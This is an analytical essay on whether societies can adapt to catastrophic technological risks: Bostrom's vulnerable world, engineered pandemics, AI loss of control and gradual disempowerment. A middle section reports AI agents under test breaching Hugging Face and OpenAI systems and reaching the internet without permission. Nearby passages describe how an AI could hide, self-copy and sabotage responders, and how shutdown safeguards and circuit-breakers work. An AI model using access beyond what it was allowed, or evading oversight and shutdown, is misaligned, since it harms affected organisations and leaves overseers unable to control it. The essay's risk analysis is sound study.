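Ordinary cybercrime mostly meets the conditions for adaptation. A criminal who locks a company's files and demands a ransom has to tell the company about the attack. One such attack rarely threatens a whole country. The lesson from it can protect everyone else, because a software company can send the same patch to all its customers. The victims, the police and the software company can all still act afterwards.

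The main weakness of adaptation is that it can be too slow. Many open-source flaws go unpatched for months, and small organisations often lack the staff to install patches safely. More funding could ease these limits, because engineers know how to fix most flaws.

Adaptation can fail in two cases. A spy who copies files without changing them may never be noticed. And if thousands of hospitals use the same program, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them on the same day, which would be much harder to survive than a thousand separate attacks over ten years.

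### A first instance that is too large

An engineered pandemic might fail the second condition. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (good for humanity) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

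Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have worked it out anyway. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and a few would use them to make bombs.

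From this, Bostrom develops the hypothesis that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three current conditions changes. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible. Countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

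Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One of his main worries is that a discovery in biology might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that are easy to get. AI could increase this risk by giving more people expert help.

Partial success is worth much less against such a threat. Halving the number of successful frauds halves the losses, but a single successful attack with a sufficiently deadly virus could be a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would release such a virus if they could, and that the police have the same independent chance of stopping each of them:

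| Chance of stopping each attacker | Chance of stopping all 800 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 45% |
| 99.99% | 92% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how Bostrom reaches a disturbing conclusion. He writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to protect itself against any black ball of this kind, in some cases before anyone invents the technology.

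The same arithmetic supports the narrower measures he suggests. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some laboratories, require licences for amateur biology, and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. If only one person in 1,000 could get the necessary equipment, and these people were no more dangerous than anyone else, on average fewer than one of the 800 would have it. Police who stopped 99% of attackers would then reduce the chance of a successful attack to below 1%, and would have to watch only 8 million people instead of 8 billion.

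This depends on having a chokepoint. Glass would be useless as a chokepoint. DNA synthesis is more suitable, but the test with disguised influenza orders showed how badly controls on it can fail.

A pandemic also differs from a bomb in that it takes weeks or months to spread, so people can respond during the first one. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public, and a deadlier virus could do most of its damage in that time. But good masks and filtered air help from the first day. An outbreak that is beyond a hard limit for a country without masks might therefore be within a soft limit for one that has stockpiled them.

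The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The history of nuclear weapons gives his view some support. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them by Bostrom's count, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. But this evidence concerns a weapon that turned out to be hard to make, and Bostrom thinks that difficulty was lucky.

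### When the system can defeat the response

Unlike a flood, an AI system pursuing a goal might change course to avoid a barrier. If people tried to stop it, it could hide what it was doing, copy itself faster than they could find the copies, or interfere with the computers they needed to respond. A system good enough at these things could make the first, third and fourth conditions all fail at once.

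In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents while testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and also got into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that it had reduced their usual refusals for the test.

Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI had not noticed its agents carrying out the hack, which lasted for days, according to people quoted by Reuters and cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

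OpenAI had missed earlier warnings too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own investigation found that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI accepted that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

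The incident was easy to survive. Amodei, despite his fears about more capable agents, notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The victim detected the attack and could respond. OpenAI was best placed to see what its own agents were doing, but its staff didn't treat the warning signs as urgent. This failure was a soft limit to adaptation, since the company could have monitored the tests more closely and stopped them sooner.

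Other companies can learn from such an incident only if they hear about it. No law required OpenAI to disclose this one, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). New laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, so the first incident a company has to report may already be very large.

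Some people think the alarm was overdone. Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's stories about its powerful products. This criticism has some merit. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI also found that it may have accidentally rewarded some of this behaviour in training.

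But poor restrictions are also a reason to worry about the next incident. Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to close each escape route it finds but cannot anticipate everything a creative AI system might do.

As far as OpenAI could tell, the models were trying to complete the tests it had set them. The incident doesn't show that they wanted power or would have resisted being shut down. It is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its agents, but weak evidence about whether people could stop a capable system that resisted.

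*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is useful for separating these claims. In one of its examples, an AI catastrophe goes through six steps: a dangerous process begins, has effects in the real world, spreads widely, defeats attempts to intervene, devastates civilisation, and leaves no way to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The agents reached the second step when they entered a few companies' systems, and then people stopped them. Anyone who expects a later incident to reach the sixth step has to explain why intervention would fail next time. The most likely explanation is that the system would be much more capable, but nobody can yet test that safely.

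### Losing the means to correct a mistake

People might also lose control without any system escaping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could permanently deprive people of influence over their own societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
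2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Lost influence in one system makes it harder to correct the others.
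6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

A town has a coffee shop because people there have money to spend, and most of them have money because employers need their work. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. Governments likewise need people to pay income tax. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

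AI can displace people without anyone intending it. If one firm has people check every decision and its rival lets AI decide, the rival will be faster and cheaper, and investors will prefer it. Young people may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the AI more necessary. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, since an obedient system can still replace the owner's employees.

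The change could also be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose workers receive 60 of the 100 units of income an economy produces. The economy then grows tenfold, while the workers' share falls to 10%. They now receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but businesses have less reason to care what they want because they account for a much smaller share of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become too expensive.

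This danger is slow, so it could easily meet the second and third conditions, but it threatens the fourth. Dockers can bargain over machines because ships need their labour, and they lose that power as machines take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues in effect extend this argument to everyone. By the time most people wanted to reverse the change, they might have lost the leverage to strike effectively, the spending power and the political influence needed to do so.

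### Replies to the gradual argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that counteracts it. People organise against threats they see, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. He finds it implausible that people would slide into powerlessness without a serious fight.

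The votes against data centres in 2026 support Jedlička's view, because people organised while most of them still had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might use the state to protect their economic position, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will resist while they still have enough power to win. Even fierce resistance can fail, as the croppers' did. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he thinks there could be major social conflict.

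A second reply is that people can hand over a task without losing it forever. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They would count the loss as permanent only if no realistic way back remained. A city that lets AI run its buses can take the job back if its contract allows this and some of its staff still know how to plan a timetable. Governments could check now whether they have a way back by asking, for each important service, how long people would need to get it running again without AI.

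People also have some influence that doesn't depend on work. Pensioners vote, and politicians court them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one even though its government came to depend less on ordinary taxes. Saudi Arabia, which also relies largely on oil, has never held a national election. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of citizens' economic leverage if they are in place first. That is only partly reassuring, because both countries still need people to staff their offices, police forces and armies, and AI might change that too.

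The argument is best read as a warning about a possible future. It explains why people could lose their influence, but not how fast this would happen or why every attempt to prevent it would fail. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. That was a fair description of the field in 2025, but it doesn't mean no plan could work.

### Why adaptation might still work

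Institutions have often learned to manage dangers that once seemed overwhelming. Cities controlled cholera with clean water and sewers, and driving became far less deadly per mile. In most such cases the first measures were poor, and people improved them after seeing what went wrong.

This record is encouraging, but it comes from societies that survived. Bostrom points out that some civilisations have been destroyed by inventions made elsewhere, such as the ships and weapons that let Europeans reach and conquer the Americas and Australia. The people who lived there had little warning, suffered enormous losses early on, and soon lost the land and political power they needed to respond. None of the four conditions for adaptation was met, although the technology wasn't a black ball for the people who invented it.

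Defenders of adaptation can also say that no single protection has to be perfect. If a harmful act has to get past four independent safeguards, and each misses 30% of attempts, fewer than 1% of attempts will get through. A model's refusals, DNA screening, disease monitoring and a stock of masks could all be mediocre and still provide good protection together.

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that one fault disables all four, nearly 6% of attempts will get through, about seven times as many as before. Such a fault could occur if a hospital, its suppliers and its regulator all used the same AI model and the model had a blind spot. Safeguards work best when different people run them with different tools, and at least one should work without a computer.

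### Preparing for a loss of control

Preparation might limit the damage even if an AI system is acting against human intentions. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible", which is roughly the difference between a soft and a hard limit. He argues that preparation can turn some of the impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

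One way to prepare is to preserve people's ability to stop an AI system. Robots could contain hardware that switches them off unless people regularly renew their permission to operate. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that nobody can override through a network. These safeguards would rely on physical and mathematical limits that no system can get around, so engineers could build them without having to outwit a superintelligent system.

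The other kind of preparation, such as backup power for hospitals and stored food for cities, would reduce the harm from shutting down networks or data centres in an emergency. A government could then act on weaker evidence. Suppose that an AI system might cause $5 trillion of damage and that a shutdown would certainly prevent it. If the shutdown costs $1 trillion, it is worthwhile only when the chance of the disaster is above 20%. Reducing the cost to $200 billion through preparation lowers that threshold to 4%.

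For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic "circuit-breakers", like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. One might have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. An AI system that actively resisted would be harder to deal with, because it could hide during a shutdown and start again afterwards. People would have to find and remove it before restoring the networks.

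Gruetzemacher acknowledges gaps in his plan. It leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, which was the part that went wrong at OpenAI. It would need cooperation between countries, and he is unsure who could manage the work. A system might also persuade somebody to renew its permission. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that engineers had trusted for decades, which is a reason to be careful about the supposed mathematical limits.

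Preparation could help against a system that escaped early, had few copies and depended on equipment people could switch off. There is much less reason to expect preparation to help against a system that was far more capable than its opponents and already ran most of the economy.

### Preparing for the wrong disaster

A society can also make the opposite mistake and prepare for a catastrophe that never comes. The main loss is then some money, and some of the preparation is useful anyway. Masks help in an ordinary flu season, and backup generators help after a storm.

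Getting surveillance wrong is much more dangerous. Suppose a worldwide system watched 8 billion people to find the 800 would-be attackers in the earlier example, and wrongly accused only one person in 10,000. It would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. The people who ran it could also use it against journalists and political opponents. The system would be meant to protect society's ability to adapt, but it could destroy that ability. If it turned out that there had been no black ball, citizens might be unable to get rid of the system, because its operators could watch anyone who organised against it.

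Emergency shutdowns carry a smaller version of the same risk. Some governments already cut off the internet during protests, and a better shutdown mechanism would make that easier.

Lost benefits are harder to see. Amodei, who wants AI to develop more slowly, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Every long delay in medical research causes deaths like his, and most of the people who die never learn what might have saved them.

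A government can't completely avoid both mistakes. Waiting for proof makes sense when the first instance is survivable, but much less sense when it isn't. Even then, a government can start with narrow, easily reversed measures, such as licences for dangerous equipment and emergency powers that expire unless legislators renew them. It should demand far stronger evidence before building something it might never be able to dismantle.

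### The four risks compared

The answers in the table are judgements about the situation in late 2026, and some would change with better preparation or more capable AI.

| | Routine cyber misuse | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control | Gradual dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm noticed? | Usually, except for quiet theft | Yes, but perhaps late | Not if the system hides it | Hard to see while incomes are rising |
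| Is the first instance survivable? | Almost always | Perhaps not | So far; unknown for more capable systems | Yes, since the harm builds up slowly |
| Is the response faster than the spread? | Often not, for small organisations | Only if supplies are ready | Unknown | It could be, if people start early |
| Do people keep the means and authority to respond? | Yes | Probably, unless institutions collapse | Not if the system controls the tools they need | Less and less as dependence grows |
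| Kind of limit | Soft | Soft with good preparation, possibly hard without it | Soft for weak systems, possibly hard for very capable ones | Soft at first, hard once there is no way back |
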